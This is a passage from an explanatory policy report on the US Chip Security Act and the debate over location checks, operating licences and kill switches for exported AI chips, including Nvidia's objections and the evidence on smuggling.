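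Petrie and Aarne's design puts a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a tamper-proof case. It could enforce licences and much more complex rules, such as a limit on the computing used to train a model. If someone broke into the case, microscopic fuses could blow and destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep that mechanism separate so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

| Design | Estimated time | Estimated cost |
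|---|---|---|
| Firmware licences (Petrie) | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version; in use within 12 months at best | No figure |
| Hardened security module (CNAS) | 18 months to 4 years | No figure |
| Thousands of security blocks (Petrie) | Years, starting with a new generation of chips | About 0.5% of the chip's area |
| Second processor in a secure case (Petrie and Aarne) | 2–4 years if it is easy to fit to existing designs; otherwise 3.7–7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development | $10–100 million for a research programme |

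These estimates are rough because chip makers publish little about their internal designs. The longest combines 1–4 years to change the leading chips with 2.7–3.9 years for older chips to fall out of use at the frontier of AI. It also assumes the chip maker is already working on the change. Ansari judges that built-in off-switches and remote disabling both still need research and development, but that software location checks are closer to use.

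The costs in the table also exclude the work of running a licensing system. A million chips on weekly licences would need 52 million licences a year. Computers could issue nearly all of them, but officials would still have to decide which owners qualified and handle appeals quickly enough to keep honest companies running.

### Foster's proposals

The bill that Foster described to Reuters in May 2025 would have given the Commerce Department six months to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing those without an export licence from starting up. An export licence is a legal permission that a chip can't read, so the start-up rules would have needed a digital equivalent.

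That digital permission would also have to expire or depend on location. Otherwise a smuggler could buy a chip in Malaysia with a valid permission and start it up in Shenzhen. If the chip checked its permission only at start-up, it could keep running after the permission expired until someone switched it off.

The Chip Security Act, which Foster co-sponsors, would require location checks but not operating licences. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026).

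Such a bill would have to specify who issues the licences, how long they last and whether chips in the United States need them too. It would also have to deal with chips already in use. Firmware updates could add licensing to some of them fairly soon, but with the weaknesses described above. If a law passed in 2027 depended on built-in hardware, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that older chips would remain important in leading AI development until sometime between late 2030 and 2035.

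### Turning a location check into a kill switch

Whoever runs the landmark records the result of an ordinary ping check, but the result doesn't affect how the chip works. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, from rebuilding.tech, therefore treats location verification as oversight and offline licensing as enforcement.

The location check would work as a kill switch only if the chip's operation depended on the result. The chip would need a way to confirm that the result was genuine, a clock or counter to tell when the result was out of date, and firmware that stopped or slowed the chip if it had not passed recently. The firmware would also have to be impossible for the owner to remove.

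If operating licences already existed, remote disabling would require no further change to the chip, because the regulator could refuse to renew the licence of any chip that failed a location check.

It is reasonable for customers to worry that tracking could lead to remote disabling. But Nvidia could add a kill switch mainly because it controls the firmware, and it has that control whether or not the chip responds to location checks. Those checks would help Nvidia or a government decide which chips to disable, but wouldn't enable either of them to do it.

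## What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a way to tell whether an exported AI chip has ended up in China. The original version from May 2025 called for a location check on every chip. Later versions let the department accept site inspections or company declarations instead, and added a clause on kill switches. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill, but the final wording was still to come.

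Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) a week later. The House bill had eight sponsors, four from each party, including Foster. The two texts are nearly identical, except that the Senate bill would require Commerce to coordinate its later studies with the Defense Department.

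### Which chips it covers

The bill defines its scope using the codes that BIS assigns to controlled products under existing export rules. Code 3A090 covers the most capable AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers that contain them. Codes ending in ".z" cover AI hardware that also falls into another controlled category, such as encryption equipment. The May 2025 bills apply to 3A090, 4A090, two of the ".z" codes and anything substantially similar.

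The requirement would take effect when someone exports a chip, sends it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it to a new user within the same country. Chips already abroad would therefore need a check only if they moved to another country or went to a new user.

Huizenga narrowed the scope in an amendment he wrote for the NDAA in June 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It excludes central processors, network switches, and products neither designed nor marketed for data centres. It also exempts chips in the United States and companies that only manufacture chips, such as Taiwan's TSMC, which makes Nvidia's. Nvidia is not exempt because it designs its chips.

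It is less clear who would have to do the checking. Huizenga's office has said the bill would apply to chip manufacturers, while the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what bills would cost, says it would apply to exporters. An exporter could be Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor. The June 2026 amendment leaves the question to Commerce, which would have to ask for public comments on which categories of people the rules should cover.

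### From a location check to a choice of methods

Under the May 2025 bills, Commerce would have had 180 days after the president signed the law to require that every covered chip be "outfitted with" location verification before export. The bills defined a "chip security mechanism" broadly, as software, firmware, hardware or a physical security measure, but it had to verify the chip's location using techniques that were already feasible when the law took effect. A ping would have qualified, but a company's annual declaration probably wouldn't have, because it isn't something a chip can be outfitted with.

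The requirement began to loosen within two months. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up copy of the bill dated 15 July 2025, changes 180 days to one year and "outfitted with" to "secured by". Under the new wording, an inspector who visits a data centre can arguably help to secure a chip without anyone adding anything to it.

By the end of August, Huizenga had a draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), that listed acceptable ways to verify a chip's location. Commerce could accept periodic audits or inventories where the chips were supposed to be, or periodic certifications from American companies that all their chips were accounted for. It could also require pings from a trusted landmark server, or choose any other method that could establish a chip's location with "significant confidence".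 The draft still called for a mechanism that "permits location verification", though it allowed people to do the verifying.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee changed the main requirement when it approved its own version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a LessWrong blog post, quotes the new requirement, under which chips would need a mechanism that could reliably show whether anyone had illegally diverted them to "destinations of concern". The June 2026 amendment defines a destination of concern as a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China, or any other country that Commerce adds. Pings suit this wording well because they can often rule out China even when they can't tell Malaysia from Indonesia. But a method no longer has to locate a chip if it can give good evidence that the chip hasn't gone to China.

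Huizenga's June 2026 amendment keeps the list of methods and adds a study before the requirement. Commerce would begin the study as soon as the law took effect, consulting chip companies, security experts and academics. It would identify possible mechanisms, estimate their costs and recommend a set that was effective, feasible and affordable and that protected American technological leadership. Its report to Congress would be due after 210 days, its proposed rules after 270 days and its final rules after a year.

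Those rules would have to require a mechanism only "to the extent consistent with" the report's recommendations, whereas the committee's version had called for one "to the maximum extent practicable". Commerce would still have to act, but how much it had to do would depend on its own study.

| Version | What exported chips would need | Deadline | Duty to report problems | Further mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
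| House and Senate bills, May 2025 | Location verification | 180 days | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Study within 1 year; Commerce must require any it finds appropriate within 2 more years |
| Huizenga's draft, August 2025 | Location verification by audit, certification, ping or another method | 1 year | Same duty, starting after 1 year | Study within 2 years; Commerce must require the improvements it identifies within 2 more years |
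| House committee version, March 2026 | A way to verify whether a chip has been illegally diverted, such as an audit, declaration or ping | 1 year | Rules must require a report when a mechanism fails to rule out diversion | Study within 2 years; Commerce may require improvements within 2 more years |
| Huizenga's NDAA amendment, June 2026 | Same choice, to the extent that Commerce's initial study supports it | 1 year, with a report after 210 days | Rules may include the same duty | Same, with a new study each year for 3 more years |
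| Final NDAA text | Location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to press reports | Unpublished as of 4 December 2026 | Unpublished | Unpublished |

The attestations in the amendment are company declarations, not cryptographic attestations. An American company, one of its subsidiaries or another company that Commerce considers reliable would confirm that it could account for all its chips. The American companies would also have to certify, in a way that Commerce could verify, that they kept the chips continuously and securely under their control, including during repair and disposal. That would suit a large American cloud company running its own data centres in Ireland or Japan. The amendment does not specify what a foreign company would have to prove.

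Offering a choice of methods makes sense because a data centre that stays off the internet for security can't answer pings, and an American cloud company with guarded buildings is less likely to smuggle its own chips than a new company in Bangkok with no history. The June 2026 amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies, so the department could require pings and surprise visits where smuggling is common and accept a declaration elsewhere.

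The danger is that Commerce could accept weak evidence everywhere. Rehman, who has no legal background, points out that the audits need only be "periodic", and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or at very short notice so that nobody can move things first. The alleged sticker-swapping in the Super Micro case supports this argument. The wording would allow Commerce to make unannounced visits but would not require them.

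Supporters have often described the bill as stricter than its later versions are. In March 2026, a few weeks before the committee vote, FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group linked to the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told its followers that advanced chips would need location verification before export. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House select committee on China, said after the vote that the bill would implement location verification. The version just approved would let Commerce implement location verification, but would also let it choose audits.

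### Reporting suspected diversion

The May 2025 bills would have required anyone with an export licence for a covered chip to report promptly to BIS any "credible information" that the chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence application, had gone to a different user, or had been tampered with, including through attempts to fool a location check. A company that did not try to find out where its chips were would have had little to report, although the location checks would have made it harder not to know.

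The committee's version would reverse the burden of proof by making Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. The rules would first have to allow a reasonable time to repeat the check or repair the mechanism.

A data centre in Kuala Lumpur might have such a poor connection that its chips reply to pings slowly enough that they could be in Shenzhen. Under the May 2025 wording, the exporter would probably have nothing to report, because a slow reply is not credible information that a chip has moved. Under the committee's wording, the exporter would have to report the chips if it couldn't fix the problem or confirm their location another way. This would catch more smuggling, since smuggled chips are more likely to stop replying than to send replies showing they are in China. It would also give BIS many more false alarms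 to sort through.

Under the June 2026 amendment, the final rules "may" include this duty, which the committee's version had made compulsory. If Commerce left it out, an exporter that discovered its checks were failing would have no duty under the Act to tell anyone. Commerce could still ask for the information, but it would need to know there was something to ask about.

### Further mechanisms and the kill-switch clause

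The May 2025 bills would also have required Commerce to study, within a year, what mechanisms chips should have besides location checks. These included ways to stop tampering, "workload verification" (checking what kind of computing a chip is doing), and ways to change how a chip works if someone has acquired it illegally. Slowing such a chip down or shutting it off would fit that last description.

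Commerce would have had to weigh each method's costs and benefits, including its effect on the chip's performance, the new security holes it might create and how much it would cost someone to get around it. If the department found any of the methods appropriate, it would then have had two years to require them on exported chips. The original bill could have led to a kill switch without another vote in Congress, though it did not mandate one.

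Huizenga's August 2025 draft removed workload verification and changes to a chip's functionality from the study. It also added a clause on kill switches, about a month after Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. Under the June 2026 version of that clause, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity.

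The clause means only that the Act doesn't tell Commerce to require a kill switch. It doesn't forbid Commerce from requiring one, and the same list of clauses preserves the department's other enforcement powers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the export controls. A future administration might argue that it could use those powers to demand operating licences. Chip makers would reply that Congress had shown it didn't want this, and a court might agree. Still, the clause refutes the claim that the current bill would force a kill switch into every chip. Foster would hardly need to plan a separate bill on operating licences if the current one did that.

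Under another clause, the Act would not direct Commerce to mandate a location check that requires physical changes to a chip. Pings can check the location of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips without such changes, while a satellite receiver built into each chip would require them.

Commerce could still strengthen the requirements later. Under the June 2026 amendment, it would have two years to study possible improvements, and would repeat the study annually for three more years. It would have to consider whether each improvement could slow chips down or introduce new vulnerabilities. The amendment says Commerce "may" require the improvements within two years after completing a study, while the May 2025 version said it "shall".

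Rehman objects that better mechanisms might not be required until about four years after the bill becomes law, a long time given how quickly AI is advancing. Four years is the maximum, so Commerce could act sooner, but it could also not act at all because the later step is now optional.

### Records, waivers and costs

The May 2025 bills, the committee's version and the June 2026 amendment would all let Commerce keep a register of exported chips, listing each chip's location and current user. Investigators could then compare a chip's reply to a location check with its recorded address. IAPS favoured this combination of a register and location checks.

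The May 2025 bills let Commerce demand the necessary information only from companies with export licences. The June 2026 amendment extends this power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips, which would help Commerce follow a server through several resales. Keeping the register is optional, but Rehman argues it should be compulsory.

The register would list a chip's user, but the required mechanisms would only have to detect illegal diversion. A Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia would not trigger them. BIS dealt with rented chips separately in its November 2026 rule.

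Commerce could also waive the requirements, but under the June 2026 amendment it would have to find that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security. It would also have to find that its other export-control powers had failed to deal with competition from foreign chips without such checks. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. These conditions would be hard to meet unless foreign chips had already taken a substantial share of the market.

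The bill could also benefit exporters. Its May 2025 preamble suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls and larger shipments to partner countries, and the June 2026 amendment would have Commerce recommend such changes to Congress. The bill does not guarantee that any country would get more chips. Commerce would also have to explain how its rules could work in countries that restrict sending data abroad, where even a chip's reply to a ping might raise legal questions.

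The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the committee's version would create enough extra work at BIS for ten full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. They would write rules, process licence applications, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The listed work does not include running a worldwide network of landmark servers, which IAPS estimates would cost at least as much again. The budget office also left out companies' spending on the mechanisms themselves, because federal budget law does not count a new condition on an export licence as a mandate on business.

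### The White House's AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended that the Commerce Department and White House officials work with industry to explore using location verification, including existing chip features, to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan set no deadline and did not propose making the checks compulsory. In that respect, Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, which starts with a study, is closer to the plan than his original bill was.

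In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga said that the bill supported the plan's recommendations and had benefited from the administration's technical assistance and from industry feedback. Technical assistance usually means that officials comment on a bill's wording and on whether their agency could carry it out. It isn't an endorsement. In December 2026, Congress was still working to make the recommendation a legal requirement.

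### The path into the defence bill

Huizenga wrote his August 2025 draft as an amendment to the previous year's NDAA, but the Chip Security Act did not become law that year. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro charges.

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March. Congress Docket's *Various Measures* (2026) lists a recorded vote with that result, and *UNANIMOUS*, a press release from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, gives the same count. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), published that afternoon, described a voice vote, but the recorded count is better evidence.

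Sponsors often try to attach their bills to the NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century, because even a unanimous committee vote doesn't guarantee a bill time on the House or Senate floor. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 4 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). Huizenga's amendment is dated 28 June. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) notes that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA by mid-October.

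House and Senate leaders then negotiated a common text while industry groups lobbied against the chip measure, even though Nvidia had privately told Foster that tracking was technically feasible, according to Newsroom America. The leaders agreed to include three chip bills but still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. He gave it on 3 December 2026, shortly before opening the hearing at which Jensen Huang testified. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose agreement the leaders needed. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Politico report that Scott had not previously signalled support for the bills.

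The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict China's access to the machines and parts needed to make advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act in April 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act*, 2026).

As of 4 December, the negotiators had not released the combined defence bill, although Faisal, citing Bloomberg, reported that they might do so within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act portion of the bill as a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that the negotiators kept the choice of methods. If they also kept the deadlines in Huizenga's June amendment and the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, Commerce's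 first report would be due in late July 2027 and its proposed rules in late September. Exporters might not have to comply until the end of 2027.

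## Nvidia's case against built-in controls, and the replies

Nvidia makes its fullest case against built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post from early August 2025. Its author, David Reber Jr., is Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia published the post in English and Chinese, days after Chinese regulators summoned the company over the H20 chip. That same week, a senior US official said Washington was discussing "software or physical changes" to make chips easier to track, as Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported. Reber was therefore writing for Chinese officials who suspected Nvidia of installing controls and for American officials who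 were considering asking for them.

Reber argues that a kill switch would give attackers a single target, and he cites an encryption chip from the 1990s as evidence that such schemes fail. He rejects the comparison with features that find or wipe a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those. He also warns that built-in controls would destroy trust in American technology.

### What the post does not cover

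Reber addresses only part of the debate in Washington. He objects to hardware kill switches and to built-in controls that can disable a chip remotely "without user knowledge and consent", but he never mentions location checks or the Chip Security Act. The closest he comes is denying that Nvidia's chips contain spyware.

Many readers took him to be rejecting location checks too. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia was urging policymakers to abandon "hardware-level tracking" as well as disabling features. Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, but suggests that the two kinds of control are the same problem for Nvidia, because either could make foreign customers distrust its chips. (Transformer discloses that its publisher receives money from the Future of Life Institute, where Petrie works.)

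Reber writes that Nvidia has always supported open software for diagnostics, performance monitoring and bug reports, provided that the customer knows about it and consents. A voluntary location tool could meet that standard. By December 2025 Nvidia had privately demonstrated one, an optional update that customers install themselves, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. In his post, Reber does not say whether Nvidia would accept the same software if a government made it compulsory.

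### A single point of failure

Reber writes that good security depends on "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others. A kill switch undermines this because an attacker who wants to shut chips down only has to defeat the switch. If every chip accepts shutdown commands signed with the same key, someone who steals that key could stop chips in thousands of data centres without breaking into any of them.

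To show what is at stake, Reber lists systems that use Nvidia's chips, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines. The proposals in Congress cover data-centre chips, so they would affect few of these systems, but hospitals and airlines also rely on data centres. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group that opposes the bill, warns that a shutdown could endanger lives if the systems that depend on the chips have no backup.

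The best reply is that Nvidia already holds a key that would be dangerous if stolen. Its chips run only firmware signed with that key, so a thief could use it to approve firmware that disables them. However, the chips' owner would still have to install that firmware, whereas a kill switch would work without the owner's help. Operating licences that owners could store, or that several governments could issue, would reduce the danger, but owners would still need someone else's permission to run their chips.

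Reber makes a strong argument against kill switches, and the bill's supporters mostly don't contest it. CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, responded to his title by saying it doesn't want backdoors, kill switches or spyware either.

The argument is much weaker against location checks. Each chip answers a ping with its own private key, so someone who extracted a key could impersonate only that chip. An attacker who took over the landmark servers could do more damage, by hiding smuggled chips or making honest owners look like smugglers, but every chip would keep running.

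Location checks carry some security risks. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law fears that an adversary could learn the locations of chips in sensitive government, military and business systems. The checks themselves would reveal little, since they usually place a chip only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. The bill would also let Commerce keep a register of exported chips, which is a more serious concern because it would list where each chip was and who was using it. The June 2026 amendment exempts chips in the United States from the checks, but allied governments and American companies abroad would still have reason to worry about a leak.

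The software that answers the pings could also have flaws. CAIS Action Fund says it would introduce "no new hardware vulnerabilities", which is probably right but leaves out software vulnerabilities. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had designed the software to shut them down. A program that only signs random numbers would need much less access to the machine than CrowdStrike's did, and outsiders could check its code for mistakes if Nvidia published it.

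The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also points out that old chips could stay in use for years with unfixed flaws. That is a good reason to put location checks in software, which owners can update, rather than in the chip's circuits.

The center's sharpest criticism is of the original version of the bill, which required Commerce to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work. The center says this would in effect make manufacturers install a kill switch. That is an exaggeration, since Commerce would first have had to find such a measure appropriate. The criticism would apply more directly to the operating-licence bill that Foster plans to introduce in 2027.

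The center has ties to the industry. Its website carries filings by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group that signed a joint letter against the bill in July 2025.

### The Clipper chip

Reber's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency developed it to encrypt phone calls and data while still allowing officials with legal authority to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. During a call, the chip also sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Officials who had intercepted the call could use this block and the stored key to decrypt it.

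In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that Clipper users could hold encrypted conversations that the government couldn't read. The receiving chip checked that the access field was genuine using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could try random fields until one passed. This took less than an hour on average. Customers showed little interest in Clipper, and its political support collapsed. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, only one commercial phone ever contained the chip.

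The center describes Blaze's discovery as a way to gain unauthorised access through the backdoor, and Reber cites it as evidence that backdoors help attackers. But Blaze had found a way for Clipper's own users to block the government's access, not a way to listen to other people's calls. This makes Clipper a better example of a control that users could evade than of one that hackers could exploit. A smuggler, like a Clipper user, has the device in hand and a strong reason to defeat the control.

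Clipper still supports Reber's case against kill switches in other ways. Both use special hardware and keys that the owner does not hold, so users must trust the keyholders not to lose or abuse them. A kill switch may be riskier, because a stolen licensing key could affect every chip that accepts it, while a stolen Clipper key would have exposed the conversations on only one device.

CAIS Action Fund gives three reasons why the comparison with the Clipper chip fails for location checks. Pings need no new hardware, the software that answers them can't read what a chip is computing, and companies rather than a secret government programme would run the process. The second reason is the most important, because Clipper was meant to give the government access to private communications, while a ping reveals only how long a reply took.

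The third reason is weaker. CAIS Action Fund says in one part of its document that companies would notify the government only after confirming that a chip had been diverted, and in another that they would do so when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The second description fits the original bill, but the reporting rule in the House committee's version could also lead companies to report many honest customers with slow connections. CAIS Action Fund also overstates the bill's protections when it says that the bill "bans" kill switches. The clause it quotes means only that the bill doesn't direct Commerce to require them.

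### Who controls the feature

Supporters of kill switches sometimes compare them to features that let people find or remotely erase a lost phone. Reber replies that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". He compares a kill switch to a remote control for a car's parking brake that the dealer keeps in case they decide the buyer shouldn't be driving.

He is right that a phone feature is a poor model for a kill switch. The phone feature works because the owner wants to find the phone. The person who controls a smuggled chip is usually the one hiding it. A shutdown command would be useless if that person could turn it off, so a kill switch has to work against the wishes of whoever has the chip.

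Nvidia's own 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining weaken Reber's suggestion that such restrictions have no place in a product after it is sold. The mining limits were much milder than a kill switch, though, because the cards still worked for other purposes and Nvidia couldn't turn off a particular customer's card.

CAIS Action Fund argues that location-checking software wouldn't be a backdoor by Reber's definition, because the chip's owner would install it, know what it did and control it. It wouldn't be spyware either, since spyware works without the user's consent. CAIS Action Fund adds that companies already collect far more revealing information about their customers' chips, such as records of power consumption, which could show when an AI company is training a model.

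That defence works for an optional tool but is less convincing for a compulsory one. Customers choose to share power-use data because it helps them run their data centres, and they can stop. Under the Chip Security Act, a customer could still switch off the location software, but doing so might trigger a report to BIS or end its access to future shipments.

A compulsory location check falls between a phone-finding feature and a kill switch. Customers carry out the check themselves, but the authorities will ask for an explanation if they don't. This is not the voluntary arrangement that Reber defended, but many customers will accept it, especially if they can choose an inspection instead.

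More of Reber's objections would apply if the location check were made harder to evade. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill and wants American AI technology to spread abroad, concedes in a July 2025 article that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof ones built into the hardware. It recommends starting with software because the hardware would probably need a lot of research. If Congress later required the hardware version, chips would contain a component that their owners couldn't remove.

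### Whether foreign customers would buy elsewhere

Reber's last argument is that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". Unlike his other arguments, this one applies to location checks almost as well as to kill switches, because customers who distrust a chip may leave even if they are wrong about it.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members sell hardware, software and cloud services, develops this argument in Dataquest India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. Mike Flynn of ITI accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify where chips are. He objects to the government requiring it because he thinks the United States would appear to be tightening its control over the technology other countries buy, and Chinese companies would then advertise their own products as "tracking-free". Flynn calls foreign concerns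 about the security of American technology unfounded, but says they already affect sales, with some countries banning certain American software from government use.

Flynn also objects to "workload verification", which would worry customers much more than a location check because it could reveal what they use their chips for. The week before the House Foreign Affairs Committee was due to consider the bill, he wrote that the latest version raised the possibility of requiring workload verification.

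Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China* raises the possibility that other regions would respond to a US requirement with rules of their own, splitting the market further. A chip maker could then have to satisfy several governments that each want their own checks in a chip and perhaps object to the others' checks.

Supporters of the bill reply that customers have few alternatives. CAIS Action Fund's *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act* cites estimates that Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, while annual demand in China for the H20 alone was 1.8 million. If Huawei can't supply its home market, it can't replace Nvidia in Malaysia or the Gulf. In 2025 Transformer also judged Chinese chips far behind in quality and scale, but noted reports that China planned to triple its production in 2026. This reply will weaken as Chinese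 output grows.

CAIS Action Fund also argues that location checks could increase exports. If the US government can't tell where chips go, it has to either restrict sales to whole regions or tolerate smuggling. Checks would let it approve more sales to reliable buyers. The BIS rule of November 2026 gives this argument some force, because most buyers in five countries now need a licence for advanced chips. For a data centre in Malaysia, a location check may be much less of a burden than waiting for a licence or being refused one. But the bill doesn't require the government to relax its licensing rules in return.

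Six companies that track international shipments of sensitive technology also say the bill would make American chip makers more competitive. They sent congressional leaders a letter supporting it on 18 June 2026, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026), and OECD's *US Industry Backs AI Chip Security Bill to Prevent Diversion to China* (2026) records their endorsement. These companies know how goods go missing in transit, and their support shows that the technology industry isn't united against the bill. But they could also gain business if exporters had to prove where their chips were.

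Neither side has good evidence about how many customers would leave. Flynn gives no estimate of lost sales, and his examples concern software rather than chips. CAIS Action Fund doesn't estimate the extra exports it expects. The loss would probably be small where Nvidia's chips are much better than the alternatives and the buyer already trusts the United States. It could be larger in China, where Nvidia may still sell some chips and where the government has been telling companies to distrust them.

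### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, has objected more directly to location checks. In March 2026 it opposed the Chip Security Act, calling the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America. The association's members would have to meet the bill's requirements.

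The controls are only partly new. Cloud companies already use attestation, and Google reportedly tracks the chips in its own data centres. Using pings to enforce export controls worldwide would be new, but the committee's version of the bill, also from March 2026, allowed companies to use site inspections instead, which are not new.

GeoComply, which sells location software, cites online finance as a precedent in its paper with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group. The US Treasury expects online financial services to know where their users are, so that they don't serve people in countries under full sanctions. It recommends using location data to check, and American agencies have issued billions of dollars in fines over such services. This shows companies can manage location checks on a large scale. But a bank that finds a customer in a sanctioned country must refuse service, which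 is closer to geofencing than to a check that leaves the chip running.

The objection that location verification is untested is stronger. A ping check has been run on an H100, and the Foundation for American Innovation quotes the people behind a demonstration as saying that a small team of software engineers built it in a few weeks. This suggests that a basic system is easy to make. But no published test has tried the method on many chips whose owners were trying to cheat, as smugglers would.

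The industry groups that wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July 2025 asked for a full review of the technology before any legislation, and wanted proof that it worked "at a global deployment scale". CAIS Action Fund calls this a catch-22, because the industry opposes using the system and cites the lack of use as evidence that it won't work. The complaint is fair if Congress must wait for proof that only a worldwide system could provide. A trial in a few countries would provide much of the missing evidence without requiring every exporter to take part. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment at least puts a study before the rules.

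Whether location verification is "potentially infeasible" depends on what the system has to achieve. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says that owners can easily fake some kinds of location data and that timing methods are often unreliable for finding a precise position. It also notes that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could belong to Google or to a shell company training a model for a Chinese customer.

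These limits are real, but investigators can often rule out China without knowing a chip's precise position. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that even an imperfect check is a useful deterrent, because a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the locations of thousands of chips at once. It overstates the accuracy of these checks when it infers "near perfect country-level accuracy" from a typical error of about 60 miles, since an error that large could place a chip near a border in the wrong country.

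The bill's sponsors take a more defensible position than some of their allies. In a document from Senator Tom Cotton's office, they acknowledge that "no tool is foolproof" and argue that the tricks used in past smuggling cases show the need for new methods.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law also expects the checks to need extra components and power, which it says would slow AI development. That could be true of new hardware, but is unlikely for pings. Even if ten landmarks each pinged a chip 20 times an hour, the chip would have to sign only 200 short messages an hour, which is trivial for a machine that does trillions of calculations a second. The infeasibility argument is stronger for data centres that stay off the internet, although the bill would let Commerce accept inspections or company declarations from them instead.

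### Whether smuggling is serious enough to justify a mandate

Nvidia has also questioned how much chip smuggling takes place. In May 2025 Huang told reporters that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026 the company had weakened this claim, saying that governments and the media had found an "insignificant" amount, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already had. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia gave this statement to MIT Technology Review, which had asked whether the company's monitoring software could help prevent smuggling.

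Epoch AI's figures contradict this. Its central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of all AI compute in China at the end of 2025. Nvidia's statement refers only to detected diversion, but the alleged cases on Epoch AI's list would alone amount to about a seventh of China's total if they were all true, or about a twelfth without the disputed Megaspeed chips. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, has called smuggling "just a fact" and said he feared that the cases his agency catches are "just the tip of the iceberg", according to CAIS Action Fund.

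The bill's supporters suspect that Nvidia plays down smuggling because the company profits from it. CAIS Action Fund quotes David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. Nvidia gets paid for a chip whether the chip ends up in Malaysia or China. That is a reason to examine its claims about smuggling carefully, but it doesn't affect whether a kill switch would be dangerous.

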